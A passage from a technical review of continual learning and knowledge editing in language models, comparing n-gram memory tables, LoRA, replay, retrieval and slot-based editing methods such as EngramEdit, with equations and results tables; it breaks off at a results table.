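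The retrofit stage complicates the comparison further, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Perplexity ended slightly below that of the original model, even in the run with TF-IDF that learned almost nothing about medicine, so the improvement probably came from the chat responses, which the LoRA and full finetuning runs never used. The improvement could also hide some damage from the medical training.

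In an earlier study, the same four researchers (Goyal and colleagues) replaced three feed-forward layers of the same Qwen model with memory layers, trained these on chat data, and then taught the model trivia facts. The memory learned quickly, while full finetuning learned little in the same number of steps and did worse at school maths. This is weak evidence for the sparse method, because they did not test LoRA and because full finetuning learned the most in the later study, so its poor result here suggests that its settings were badly chosen.

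N-gram memories can also be added to finished models. *When to Adapt* (2026) describes an adapter that places small hashed tables beside the attention layers at four depths of a frozen Qwen3-4B. A mask blocks any n-gram that has no entry in the tables, so the memory adds nothing at those positions. A small scaling factor would only reduce the memory's effect, equally on all text.

### Why one memory learned as much as LoRA and the other did not

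With sparse updates, Lin and colleagues' model learned as much as it did with LoRA, but Gupta and colleagues' model gained only about half as much as with LoRA. The scaling factor explains part of this difference, since the model learned more when that factor was trainable.

A shortage of parameters is a less likely cause, because the three memory layers hold about 44 million trainable values, compared with 9 million in LoRA. But with 512 slots selected per layer in each of 11,250 steps, the average slot received about 350 updates, compared with at most half an update in Lin and colleagues' experiment with trivia facts. Their method could store different facts in different slots, whereas the smaller tables had to reuse the same slots for thousands of exam questions.

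Pretraining may matter too. Lin and colleagues' memory had learned during pretraining which slots to use for which kinds of text. Gupta and colleagues trained their keys only on chat responses and then froze them, so the model may read mostly the same slots for questions about quite different medical topics. They suggest preparing the memory with medical text instead, but they haven't tested this.

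The tasks also differ. Lin and colleagues asked their model about facts they had just taught it, while Gupta and colleagues tested theirs on unseen exam questions, so it had to improve at answering medical questions in general. Two other results suggest that this difference matters. Goyal and colleagues added their memory late, yet it learned trivia facts well. Wu used a model pretrained with its n-gram table, but updating the table taught it difficult tasks less well than LoRA did.

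The pattern fits the idea that slots are good at storing separate facts but less good at improving a skill. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in model size, optimiser and type of table. Training Lin and colleagues' model on the medical questions would be a much better test.

### What the tests of forgetting leave out

Both main studies measure forgetting with a few tests, mostly of factual recall, plain language modelling and maths. Neither tests whether the model still follows instructions, writes code or refuses dangerous requests. These omissions could matter, because *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 on clinical guidelines, found LoRA's largest losses on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The model lost 11.1 points in one run and 14.1 in another. Sparse updates might do better on such a test, but the existing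 results do not show it.

A lower score also doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a model without a memory table. They trained a LoRA for each fact and merged it into the weights before teaching the next.

For some facts, the model then answered every question wrong. It still typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating the fact. About two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from facts that it had learned later. Something similar may have lowered the Natural Questions scores in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where the model had just been trained on a thousand trivia statements. If so, the 89% drop overstates how much knowledge full finetuning destroyed, although a user would still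 get wrong answers.

### Better finetuning without a memory table

LoRA is a reasonable baseline among methods that train few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods in twelve settings and found that LoRA forgot least in nine. Compared with full finetuning, LoRA forgot less in both memory studies, but it learned less and forgot more in the Brazilian study.

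The training text can matter more than the choice between them. O'Neill and colleagues first taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats. After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen. It correctly answered 46% when they instead used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

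The training text for the later facts determined how much the model forgot. In a separate test, the model was taught one fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% when the later ten were taught with repeated statements and 44% to 48% when they were taught with varied examples, regardless of how the first fact had been taught. The repeated statements also changed the weights more, so smaller updates may explain part of the benefit of varied examples. Lin and colleagues' paraphrases were more varied than repeated statements but less varied than these examples, so LoRA and full finetuning might have caused less forgetting with more varied data.

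A developer can also add parameters without making the updates sparse. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026) doubles the width of a feed-forward layer by copying its weights and halving the output of each copy. The two halves add up to the old output, so the model's outputs are unchanged before training. Training then changes only the new copy. On Gemma3-1B, this matched full finetuning on tasks such as translation, with almost no loss on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

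The new weights act on every input, so updating rarely used slots cannot be the only way to avoid forgetting. But the method adds far more parameters than a small memory does. It adds about 60% of the model's size if every layer grows, or 30% if ten layers do, while Gupta and colleagues' memory added about 10%. No experiment has compared the two methods directly.

(The scores for full finetuning in this study are another warning about what such tests measure. Accuracy on WinoGrande fell almost to zero after some tasks, although each question has only two possible answers and guessing would get half of them right. The model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.)

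### Replay

Lin and colleagues argue against replay because the old data keeps growing, but they did not compare their method with it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, offer a way around the objection: the model generates its own old data. Before finetuning, they freeze a copy of the model and let it write text without a prompt. They then train on

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

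where the first term measures errors on the new data and the second measures how far the model's predictions on the generated text have moved from those of the frozen copy. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training resists such changes.

Training on a batch of replay text alongside each batch of new data nearly removed forgetting when a model with 205 million parameters learned maths. It also worked when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The method doesn't require storing the original training data, but the replay text adds to the compute needed for training.

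When Marek and colleagues used text from another model's training data as replay and trained Llama to predict the next token, it forgot more than with no replay. Penalizing changes in its predictions worked well even with this substitute text. The use of substitute text may be why replay did little in the Brazilian study, where half of the training data came from a general web corpus. Replay gave a small benefit in that study with less training data, but always reduced learning.

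Replay also has limits over long sequences. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught models 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. After the last set, models trained with ordinary finetuning retained 1.2% of the answers, and those trained with the best single remedy retained 8.1%. Combining generated replay with two other constraints and a new LoRA for each set raised this to 34.9%. These figures do not show which method is better, because they concern material learned during finetuning, whereas Lin and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge from pretraining.

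Marek and colleagues also found that even replay cannot prevent forgetting if a small model has almost no spare capacity left after pretraining. A memory table could add capacity for new facts while replay protects old predictions, so replay and sparse updates may work well together.

### Retrieval

For facts, the obvious alternative to training is retrieval, which stores new information as text, searches it when a question arrives and puts the best matches into the prompt. The weights stay fixed, so the model forgets nothing, and deleting a fact means deleting a line of text. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural solution for the tasks they tested, but did not compare their method with it.

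Li compared retrieval with writing to memory slots, using small models with n-gram memories and facts about individual users. With 100 stored facts and questions worded like the stored text, retrieval was almost perfect, while the written slots gave the right answer 68% of the time. When the questions were reworded, retrieval fell to between 60% and 75%. The slots reached 96.9%, but only because Li had written each fact under every expected wording, and this test covered just 16 facts. Retrieval also used 16 to 63 prompt tokens per question, while the slots used none.

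Li also reports that slots overtake retrieval once there are more than about 100 facts to search, but the test favours the slots. The retriever had to search up to 1,000 facts, most of them about other people, while the table held only the 34 facts about one user. A real system could limit its search to that user's facts. When Li gave both methods the same extra training in answering questions from facts, retrieval stayed ahead even with 1,000 facts, by 47% to 44%. When the table held 1,000 facts, it recalled only 35% of them.

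Lin and colleagues reply that, beyond learning facts, they also want models to get better at coding or reasoning through experience, and it is hard to see what a retriever should look up for that. This is a good reason to keep working on weight updates, but their own experiments cover only factual questions. Gupta and colleagues' test came closer to measuring a skill, and there sparse updates learned less than LoRA.

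## Interference between stored updates

After a developer adds seven batches of new knowledge to a model, one after another, the model may be worse at the maths and coding it could do at the start. It may also have lost part of the second batch while learning the fifth. People call both of these forgetting, but a method can prevent one and still cause severe forgetting of the other kind. Most results for sparse updates so far concern damage to the original model, and they provide little evidence about how well the model retains earlier updates as later ones are added.

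### Two kinds of drift

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu measures both harms on the model's internal states. For a fixed set of prompts, let the rows of $S$ be the vectors that reach the output layer at the last prompt token, and let $S'$ be the same vectors after further training. The relative drift is

$$r = \frac{\|S' - S\|}{\|S\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A drift of 100% means that the change is as large as the original vectors.

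Base drift is the difference between the updated model and the original on 128 maths problems and 64 coding problems that no update covers. Task drift is the difference between the updated model and the checkpoint saved just after it learned a task, measured on 64 unseen examples of that task.

Drift need not change an answer. Suppose the correct token leads a rival by a margin $m$ in the model's scores, and the frozen output layer holds the vectors $u_y$ and $u_c$ for the two tokens. If the internal state moves by $e$, the lead becomes exactly

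$$m' = m + (u_y - u_c)^\top e.$$

For this pair of tokens, only the part of the drift along $u_y - u_c$ changes the lead. A small drift in this direction can reverse the lead, even if a large drift in other directions does not change it.

### Why the harm gathers on shared slots

Let $T$ be the table and $\Delta T$ the change that training makes to it. Let $R(x)$ record which slots the tokens of an input $x$ read, and $h(x)$ the internal state just before the lookup. The lookup's contribution to the model then changes by

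$$\Delta J(x) = G\bigl(h(x), (T + \Delta T)R(x)\bigr) - G\bigl(h(x), T R(x)\bigr)$$

where $G$ stands for the frozen projections, gate and convolution. Nothing below the lookup has changed, so $h(x)$ is the same in both terms. If the input reads no changed slot at any position, $\Delta T R(x)$ is zero and the two terms are identical, so the model's output for that input stays exactly the same.

For inputs that do read changed slots, Wu derives a bound in *Delta N-gram*:

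$$D^2 \le C \sum_j m_j \,\|\Delta T_j\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the root-mean-square drift over a set of prompts, $m_j$ is the average number of times one of these prompts reads slot $j$, and $\Delta T_j$ is how far that slot has moved. The constant $C$ depends on the frozen network. A slot that every prompt reads once counts as much as a hundred slots that have moved equally far but are each read by only one prompt in a hundred.

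The bound assumes that no gate score changes sign between the old and new tables and that the later layers respond smoothly. Models such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can violate the second assumption because they send each token through a few of several hundred sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny change can alter which experts they use.

For ordinary text, $m_j$ is zero for nearly all the slots that a new task changes, but for an older task with the same prompt format, it is large for every slot that belongs to the format. The choice of optimiser can limit how far these shared slots move, but it cannot reduce the overlap.

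Sparse memory finetuning can also overwrite earlier updates. Its slot score steers updates away from slots that the model reads when processing general text, but it doesn't protect a slot that only an earlier update uses. A developer could reduce this problem by adding each finished batch to the background counts, but that would leave fewer slots for later facts.

### Seven languages in sequence

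Wu taught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to inflect words in Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, in that order. Each language supplied 5,000 training examples, and each example gave a word and the grammatical form required. The experiment compared three ways of storing the updates, with the same data in the same order:

- Table only: train the slots that the current language's examples read, and freeze everything else.
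- Shared LoRA: train one LoRA adapter throughout, so that each language changes the numbers that earlier languages trained.
- Merged LoRA: train a new adapter for each language and add it permanently to the backbone before the next.

The updates for the seven languages together changed 666,747 slots, or 0.21% of the table. Each update after the first changed between 1,277 and 4,911 slots that earlier updates had also changed.

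| After all seven languages | Table only | Merged LoRA | Shared LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base drift, maths | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| Base drift, code | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Maths problems solved (71 of 128 originally) | 68 | 94 | 32 |
| Coding problems solved (51 of 64 originally) | 55 | 55 | 52 |
| Average task drift | 39% | 30% | 38% |
| Average rise in loss on earlier languages | 0.305 | 0.157 | 0.300 |
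| Accuracy over all seven languages | 56.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |

Updating only the table changed the base model least, and the drift soon stopped growing. On maths, drift was 25% after the first language and stayed between 21% and 26% after that. With shared LoRA, it rose from 46% to 97%. With merged LoRA, it started at 45%, peaked at 76% after the fifth language and ended at 64%. On code, drift increased with every language for both LoRA methods.

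The individual table updates largely cancelled out, though they were not small. If the seven changes to the maths states had pointed in unrelated directions, they would have added up to a drift of about 69%. They probably cancelled out because the updates for every language rewrote the same few slots, moving them back and forth.

Base drift is a poor guide to damage, however. Merged LoRA moved the maths states by 64%, yet the model solved 23 more maths problems than before. Much of this change reflects the format of the answers. The scoring program could not read a final answer in 56 of the original model's solutions, compared with 33 after merged LoRA, 96 after shared LoRA and 59 after table updates. After table updates, the model failed ten maths problems it had previously solved and solved seven it had previously failed. It still solved every coding problem it had solved before.

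For stored knowledge, however, table-only training had the largest task drift of the three methods on five of the six earlier languages, and its average loss on those languages rose as much as with shared LoRA. At layer 9, seven layers after the lookup, the internal states had already drifted by 31% on prompts from earlier languages, but by only 4% on maths prompts. Training on later languages had rewritten slots that the earlier ones still used, including those for the chat format that appears in every example.

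Across the 18 combinations of language and method, task drift correlated strongly with the rise in loss (rank correlation 0.85). Base drift was a poor guide to forgetting, since the method with the least base drift caused about as much forgetting as the method with the most. A developer who monitors only general benchmarks would therefore miss this kind of forgetting.

Table updates also taught the model difficult languages less well than LoRA did. Just after training on Northern Sami, the model answered 13 of 64 test items correctly with table updates, compared with 31 or 32 with LoRA. For Navajo, it answered 6 correctly, compared with 23 with LoRA. Accuracy later fell by an average of 7.3 points with table updates, 7.0 with merged LoRA and 11.7 with shared LoRA. The table's figure is hard to interpret because the model had fewer correct answers to lose in the difficult languages.

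Some of the gap in learning may come from how the methods were compared. Training on each language adjusted 8 to 24 million parameters in the table, while a LoRA adapter had 2.79 billion, of which any one token used about 80 million. All three methods also used the same peak learning rate, and Wu suggests trying a higher one for new content in the table.

Wu concludes that online updates should go only into the table, because any drift that keeps growing will eventually degrade the base. The worry is reasonable for a model that never stops learning, but seven tasks are too few to show this happening. In these tests, merged LoRA learned about as well as shared LoRA, forgot least and did not visibly harm maths or code. Wu recommends merged LoRA only as an occasional step in which developers merge stable knowledge into the backbone and then test the model thoroughly.

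An earlier experiment on Llama-3-8B, which has no memory table of its own, gave a similar pattern. Wu attached a new table filled with zeros. Base drift averaged 6%, compared with 30% for merged LoRA and 51% for shared LoRA, yet loss on earlier languages rose by 0.69 with the table and by 0.46 with merged LoRA. (The merged adapters had more training data in that experiment.)

The Qwen experiment is a single run with one task order. Its seven tasks also share one prompt template, which probably makes interference worse than in a stream of varied documents.

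### Writing without gradients

Training slots by backpropagation is slow and overwrites the original table. *Delta N-gram* instead keeps the original table $T^0$ fixed and stores new knowledge in an overlay $\Delta$, so the model reads $T^0 + \Delta$. A writer network with 4.1 million parameters computes the overlay using only forward passes. Switching the overlay off restores the original model.

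Wu's writer processes text in blocks. For each read $a$ of a slot, it looks at the frozen model's internal states at that token, at the next four tokens and across the block. It then produces a target vector $v_a$ and a gate $\beta_a$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the slot should move towards the target. If the block reads slot $j$ a total of $n_j$ times, the update is

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{a \to j} \beta_a, \qquad \Delta_j \leftarrow (1 - w_j)\,\Delta_j + \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{a \to j} \beta_a v_a.$$

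Suppose a slot holds a single number, its overlay starts at 0, and a block reads it twice, with targets 4 and 2 and gates 0.5 and 0.25. Then $w_j = 0.375$ and the overlay becomes 1.25. If the same block repeats with the same gates, the overlay moves to 2.03. Further repetitions bring it closer to 3.33, the average of the two targets weighted by their gates. However often a phrase recurs, its overlay never grows longer than the longest target.

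This requires dividing by $n_j$. If the rule summed the gates instead, 20 reads with a gate of 0.25 would multiply the old overlay by $1 - 5 = -4$, and the overlay would explode after a few such blocks.

Wu trained the writer on 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The model predicted each block from what the writer had stored so far, and training adjusted what the writer stored to reduce the error on later blocks. After training, the writer stayed fixed and needed no labels.

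A small question-answering prototype still gave all 16 of its first answers after the finished writer stored a second fact in each case. When gradient steps wrote to the same table instead, only two to four of those answers survived. Longer sequences were harder. Of 64 facts written in runs of 16, the model answered 46 correctly right after writing them but only 19 at the end.

For the seven languages, Wu used the version trained on ordinary text and made one write per example. One writer interpreted each example with the original model. A second, memory-aware writer interpreted it with the overlay switched on, so earlier writes could influence later ones.

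| | Gradient updates | Plain writer | Memory-aware writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later change in accuracy, first six languages | −7.29 points | −0.26 points | −0.52 points |
| Average task drift | 39.2% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| Base drift, maths / code | 26% / 15% | 42% / 24% | 40% / 23% |
| Correct test items at the end, of 448 | 255 | 125 | 129 |
| Net items gained by writing a language's own examples | not measured | −12 | −7 |

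A loss of 0.26 points is one test item out of 384, compared with 28 for gradient updates. But the model had learned almost nothing from the writers, so it had little to lose. On balance, writing a language's examples made the model slightly worse at that language. The model failed both to generalise to new words and to recall most of the examples it had stored. Given 448 of those exact examples, it reproduced only 23% of the answers with the plain writer and 25% with the memory-aware one.

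The writers did store something when the test resembled their training. Wu let the plain writer process a news report and then had the model predict a later report on the same event. The overlay lowered the loss by 0.068 per token. An overlay from an unrelated report lowered it by 0.044, so the remaining 0.024 was specific to the event. After 16 unrelated articles, interference had reduced the event-specific part by nearly half, to 0.013, although the total benefit was still 0.063.

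The position of the answer may explain why news worked and inflection did not. When the model continues a news report, it can read a slot at the same phrase where the writer filled it. In the inflection tasks, the model predicts the first token of every answer at the end of the chat template, where all prompts read the same 16 slots, so the answers for thousands of words share those slots. The model would have to use slots read earlier in the prompt, at the word itself, and carry their contents forward by attention. Gradient updates reached 56.9% accuracy this way, so the frozen backbone can use slots like this. Wu suspects that the writer never learned to store answers that way because it was trained only to predict running text.

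### Heavily shared slots

The writers' higher base drift comes largely from the eight slots for a colon followed by a line break, described earlier. Undoing the changes to these slots cut the drift of the maths states at layer 2 by more than 98% for both writers, after both the first language and the last. At the output the reduction was smaller, from 42% to 19% for the plain writer and from 40% to 27% for the memory-aware one. The remaining drift came from other slots and from attention, which carries changes from earlier positions.

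These slots also explain how a writer can have high base drift and low task drift at once. They grew to several times their original length during the first language. Over the next six languages, the plain writer's changes to them shifted by only 9%. Base drift is measured from the original table, so it includes the whole displacement, while task drift includes only what happens after a task ends.

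The update rule cannot prevent this, because it limits a slot by the length of the writer's targets and takes no account of the slot's original length. Wu proposes a cap:

$$\Delta_j \leftarrow \Delta_j \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{c\,\|T^0_j\|}{\|\Delta_j\|}\right)$$

With $c = 1$, for instance, no change could exceed the length of the original slot. (Cai and colleagues address the same problem with their penalty on frequently reused n-grams.)

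Sharing slots can do harm that barely shows up in ordinary measures of damage to the base model. In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached new n-gram tables to GPT-2, a small older model, and taught it 50 invented facts such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". Training only the slots was enough for the model to complete all 50 sentences, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by less than 0.1%.

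The researchers then gave the model the beginnings of similar sentences about 50 other invented subjects it had never seen. In 69% of cases, it answered with a fact about a subject from the training set, such as another city's founding date. The last three words of the prompt, "in the year", do not include the subject's name. For every prompt, training had changed all the slots that the model read at that final position.

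The subjects were invented, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them that could have made the new answers less likely. The rate might therefore be lower for real subjects. Still, a developer who checked only perplexity would have concluded that the updates were harmless.

### Conditions for a write to succeed

So far the question has been what a successful write does to other knowledge. Some writes fail from the start. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, measure write coverage, the share of test prompts for which the model ranks the stored answer's token first when the prompt uses a trained wording. They propose that good coverage requires three conditions:

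- The memory must feed into the backbone at full width. In a model with 283 million parameters, 146 of 150 test prompts succeeded with a full-width connection and 68 with a narrow one.
- The backbone must have had enough pretraining. Two undertrained models with 7 billion parameters managed 8 and 1 of 150.
- The gate must be trainable. With a frozen gate none of 150 prompts succeeded, compared with 143 to 145 when training could adjust it.

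These results probably depend on the particular models and don't establish a general rule. The clearest example is the GPT-2 experiment, where the gate's weights were also frozen but the model still learned every sentence. A trainable gate may matter only when the gate initially blocks the memory.

The evidence on pretraining is also mixed. Gao and colleagues wrote the same facts into six checkpoints of a model with 779 million parameters and counted 4, 8, 48, 52, 56 and 63 successes out of 150. They interpret the jump between 20,000 and 40,000 pretraining steps as a threshold. But in another experiment on the same family of models, 44 to 59 prompts already succeeded at 20,000 steps. Where the jump occurs, and perhaps whether it occurs at all, must therefore depend on how the researchers wrote or scored the facts. In *Writability and the Pathway*, the same researchers write that their results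 do not support a general three-condition criterion.

Gao and colleagues tested individual writes to the table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large released model. For each of 132 prompts, they tried to make the first token of a chosen answer the model's top prediction by changing only slots. They succeeded in all 132 cases, although the token was already the top prediction in 39 of them. They restored the table after each attempt, so the result shows that individual writes work, but not how many the table can hold at once.

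### Coverage falls as facts accumulate

*Atoms, Not Knowledge* reports that coverage falls steeply as more facts are stored together. Gao and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, varied the number of facts and tested each case with 150 prompts. They describe the setting as production scale but do not name the model. The last column below multiplies coverage by the number of facts to give a rough estimate of how many the model had stored, assuming the test prompts were representative.

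| Facts written | Coverage | Facts stored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.0% | 49 |
| 100 | 76.0% | 76 |
| 200 | 64.7% | 129 |
| 500 | 38.0% | 190 |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 127 |

Going from 500 facts to 1,000 lowered the percentage and apparently also the total. By this estimate, a developer with that training budget would have ended up with more facts by writing only 500.

The decline has at least two possible causes. With a fixed training budget, each fact receives one-twentieth as much training when there are 1,000 facts as when there are 50, so many may never be learned properly. Or the model may learn a fact and then lose it when training on other facts changes the same slots.

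When Gao and colleagues raised the training budget tenfold at 200 facts, coverage was high again, so the table could hold that many. This favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because longer training also gives shared slots more time to reach values that suit several facts. Li trains all of a user's slots together for that reason.

A figure caption in the paper attributes the interference to address collisions, in which different phrases happen to hash to the same slot. According to the main text, however, collisions alone would be about ten thousand times too rare to explain it, and the paper leaves the mechanism open. This estimate does not rule out interference from shared wording. If two facts both contain "was founded in the year", the model reads the same slots for those words in each, even without a hash collision.

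The researchers also fitted an exponential curve to the five points:

$$\text{coverage} \approx 102\% \cdot e^{-0.00212K}$$

where $K$ is the number of facts. It fits slightly better than a model in which each fact needs a minimum amount of training. But it predicts 92% at 50 facts and 83% at 100, missing the measured values by more than six points each, and five points are too few to identify a cause from the shape of a curve.

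A more direct test would hold the training per fact constant, so that 1,000 facts got twenty times the training budget of 50 facts. If coverage returned to 98%, the shortage of training would explain the decline, but if it stayed low, the facts would have to be interfering with each other. Neither problem appears with small numbers of facts. Gao and colleagues wrote four facts and then eight in sequence, and found no measurable loss of the earlier ones.

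## Editing a single fact

Suppose a model gives Alex's employer as Lab M, but Alex has since moved to Lab N. A developer can correct this with an edit, which changes one fact. The fact has a subject $s$ (Alex), a relation $r$ (employer) and an object $o$ (Lab M). After the edit, the model should give the new object $o^*$ (Lab N), and its other answers should stay the same.

In editing, the developer knows in advance which fact should change and what the new answer is, whereas in continual learning the developer has a body of new text and wants the model to learn whatever is useful in it. The developer can therefore test an edited model on closely related facts, while tests of forgetting mostly cover broad abilities.

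### Measuring an edit

Researchers score edits on three measures. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit, generalization is success on paraphrases that the editing method never saw, and specificity is correct behaviour on unrelated prompts. CounterFact, a common benchmark, uses false facts so that the model is unlikely to know them already. One of its edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English:

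| Measure | Prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English scores above French |
| Generalization | Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | English scores above French |
| Specificity | The native language of Montesquieu is | French scores above English |

The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. An edit can therefore count as successful on CounterFact even if the model would write a third answer.

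ZsRE, another benchmark, consists of questions with supplied answers, such as which university Watts Humphrey attended. It uses stricter scoring, feeding the correct answer to the model token by token and counting how often the model's top prediction matches the next token. It tests specificity with questions from Natural Questions.

### Editing ordinary layers

Most earlier editing methods change a feed-forward layer. They treat its last weight matrix $W$ as a store that maps a vector $k$, which represents the subject, to an output $v = Wk$. ROME (2022) searches for an output $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer, then adds

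$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where $C$ summarises the inputs that the layer receives from ordinary text. The new matrix maps $k$ exactly to $v^*$ and changes the outputs for ordinary inputs as little as possible. MEMIT (2023) solves for many edits together and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) also restricts the change to directions that a sample of preserved inputs does not use. All three methods still change a matrix that other inputs pass through, and the damage can add up. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) found that ROME had lost its earlier edits and all its specificity after 25 edits in a row, while MEMIT kept both in the same kind of test.

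Finetuning a model to change one fact does the most damage to its answers about similar facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained a separate LoRA for each test case. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B still correctly answered 83% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right, but only 42% of those about the same relation for other subjects. The model could also often repeat a new fact but not reason from it.

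### Slots follow the wording

Slot edits avoid some of this damage because they can affect only inputs that read a changed slot. In an n-gram memory, however, a paraphrase of the edited fact may not read a changed slot, so the edit would not affect it. In Wu's small question-answering prototype, the model did no better on paraphrased questions than it did with an empty memory.

How much this matters depends on where in the prompt the method stores the fact. Li stores it at the end, just before the answer. A fact stored after "My favorite spice is" is then unavailable after "I love the spice", because the two phrases end differently.

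Cai and colleagues write the edit at the last token of the subject's name instead. An n-gram entirely within the name is the same in every sentence that uses the name. If "Danielle" and "Darrieux" were one token each, the model would look up the 2-gram "Danielle Darrieux" for both the edit prompt and the paraphrase in the table, but it would look up the 3-gram "of Danielle Darrieux" only for the edit prompt.

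The disadvantage is that the name does not identify the relation, so a question about where Darrieux was born reads the same 2-gram. The frozen backbone has to combine the changed vector with the rest of the sentence so that only answers about her language change.

### How EngramEdit works

EngramEdit, the method of Cai and colleagues, first instructs the model to write four paraphrases of the edit prompt with different wording just before the subject. Those words determine which longer n-grams the model reads at the end of the subject's name.

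The method then works out what the memory would have to supply for the model to give the new answer. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that the memory supplies at the last subject token of phrasing $x$. The method adds the same perturbation $\delta$ to this vector in all five phrasings, freezes the model and optimises only $\delta$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{5}\sum_x L(x, o^*; \delta) + R(\delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \rho\,\|h(x_0)\|$$

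Here $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the new answer's tokens, and $x_0$ is the original prompt. The term $R$ penalises both large perturbations and changes in how the model continues a sentence such as "Danielle Darrieux is a". With $\rho = 32$, the limit on the length of $\delta$ is loose, and values of $\rho$ from 8 to 64 gave similar results.

The method next links the phrasings to slots by building a matrix $A$ for a batch of 100 edits, with a row for each phrasing and a column for each distinct n-gram. The entry $A_{pj}$ is 1 if the model looks up n-gram $j$ at the end of the subject in phrasing $p$, and 0 otherwise. The method uses n-grams of two, three and four tokens, so each row has at most three 1s.

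Finally, it solves for all the slot changes together. If $u_j$ is the change to slot $j$ and $b_p$ is the perturbation that phrasing $p$ needs, it minimises

$$\sum_p \Bigl\|\sum_j A_{pj}u_j - b_p\Bigr\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\,\|u_j\|^2.$$

The first sum measures how far each phrasing is from its target, and the second penalises large changes. With the vectors $u_j$ and $b_p$ stacked as the rows of $U$ and $B$, and the penalties on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, the unique solution is

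$$U^* = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^\top B.$$

The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common n-grams, which unrelated text is more likely to read. The researchers set

$$\lambda_j = 0.05\,(\eta_j + 9\pi_j) + 0.01,$$

where $\eta_j$ is 8 for a 2-gram, 2 for a 3-gram and 1 for a 4-gram. The number $\pi_j$ ranks the n-gram from 0 to 1 by its frequency in Wikipedia among n-grams of the same length. The penalty therefore ranges from 0.06 for a rare 4-gram to 0.86 for the most common 2-gram. Sparse memory finetuning either selects a slot or leaves it alone, while EngramEdit allows any of these slots to change but makes large changes to common ones costly.

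Cai and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound similar to Wu's bound on drift, but theirs covers only the memory's contribution.

EngramEdit stores each change in an overlay under the exact n-gram and leaves the pretrained table unchanged. It adds the change whenever that n-gram occurs, so two phrases that happen to share a table row do not receive each other's edits. After 5,000 edits, the overlay holds 22,778 vectors, or about 70 million numbers. The experiments therefore test a small collision-free store that feeds into the model at the same place as the table, which is easier than rewriting the shared rows.

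### A worked example

Suppose that the memory's output is a single number and that two phrasings of a fact each need it to rise by 1. Both phrasings read a shared slot, which changes by $a$, and each also reads a private slot. The private slots change by $b$ and $c$. If the shared slot has penalty $\lambda_a$ and the private ones have penalty 0.1, the method minimises

$$(a+b-1)^2 + (a+c-1)^2 + \lambda_a a^2 + 0.1\,(b^2 + c^2).$$

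The private slots play identical roles, so $b = c$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$1 - a - b = 0.1\,b = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a a.$$

If $\lambda_a$ is also 0.1, then $b = a/2$. The shared slot moves by 0.645 and each private slot by 0.323. The shared slot moves further because the same change helps both phrasings. If $\lambda_a$ is 1 instead, then $b = 5a$, so each private slot moves five times as far as the shared slot.

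| | All penalties 0.1 | Shared slot's penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the shared slot | 0.645 | 0.154 |
| Change to each private slot | 0.323 | 0.769 |
| Total for each phrasing (target 1) | 0.968 | 0.923 |

The higher penalty reduces by about three quarters the effect on unrelated text that reads the shared slot, and the two phrasings still get most of the required change. But a new paraphrase that reads only the shared slot now gets a change of 0.154 instead of 0.645. The penalty can therefore reduce generalization unless the generated paraphrases cover enough different wordings.

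A conflict arises when two facts share a slot. Suppose each fact has one phrasing, which reads the shared slot and a private one, and the facts need changes of 1 and −1. With all penalties at 0.1, the shared slot does not change, and the private slots change by 0.909 and −0.909. Without private slots, no change to the shared slot could satisfy both facts.

### Results after 2,000 edits

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite. Because this model uses experts, the researchers did not compare with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. They used MoEEdit, which applies similar ideas to experts, and UnKE, which changes an expert layer to match target outputs. They also tried finetuning an expert layer and finetuning only the overlay vectors for n-grams at the end of the subject. The scores are percentages:

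| | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
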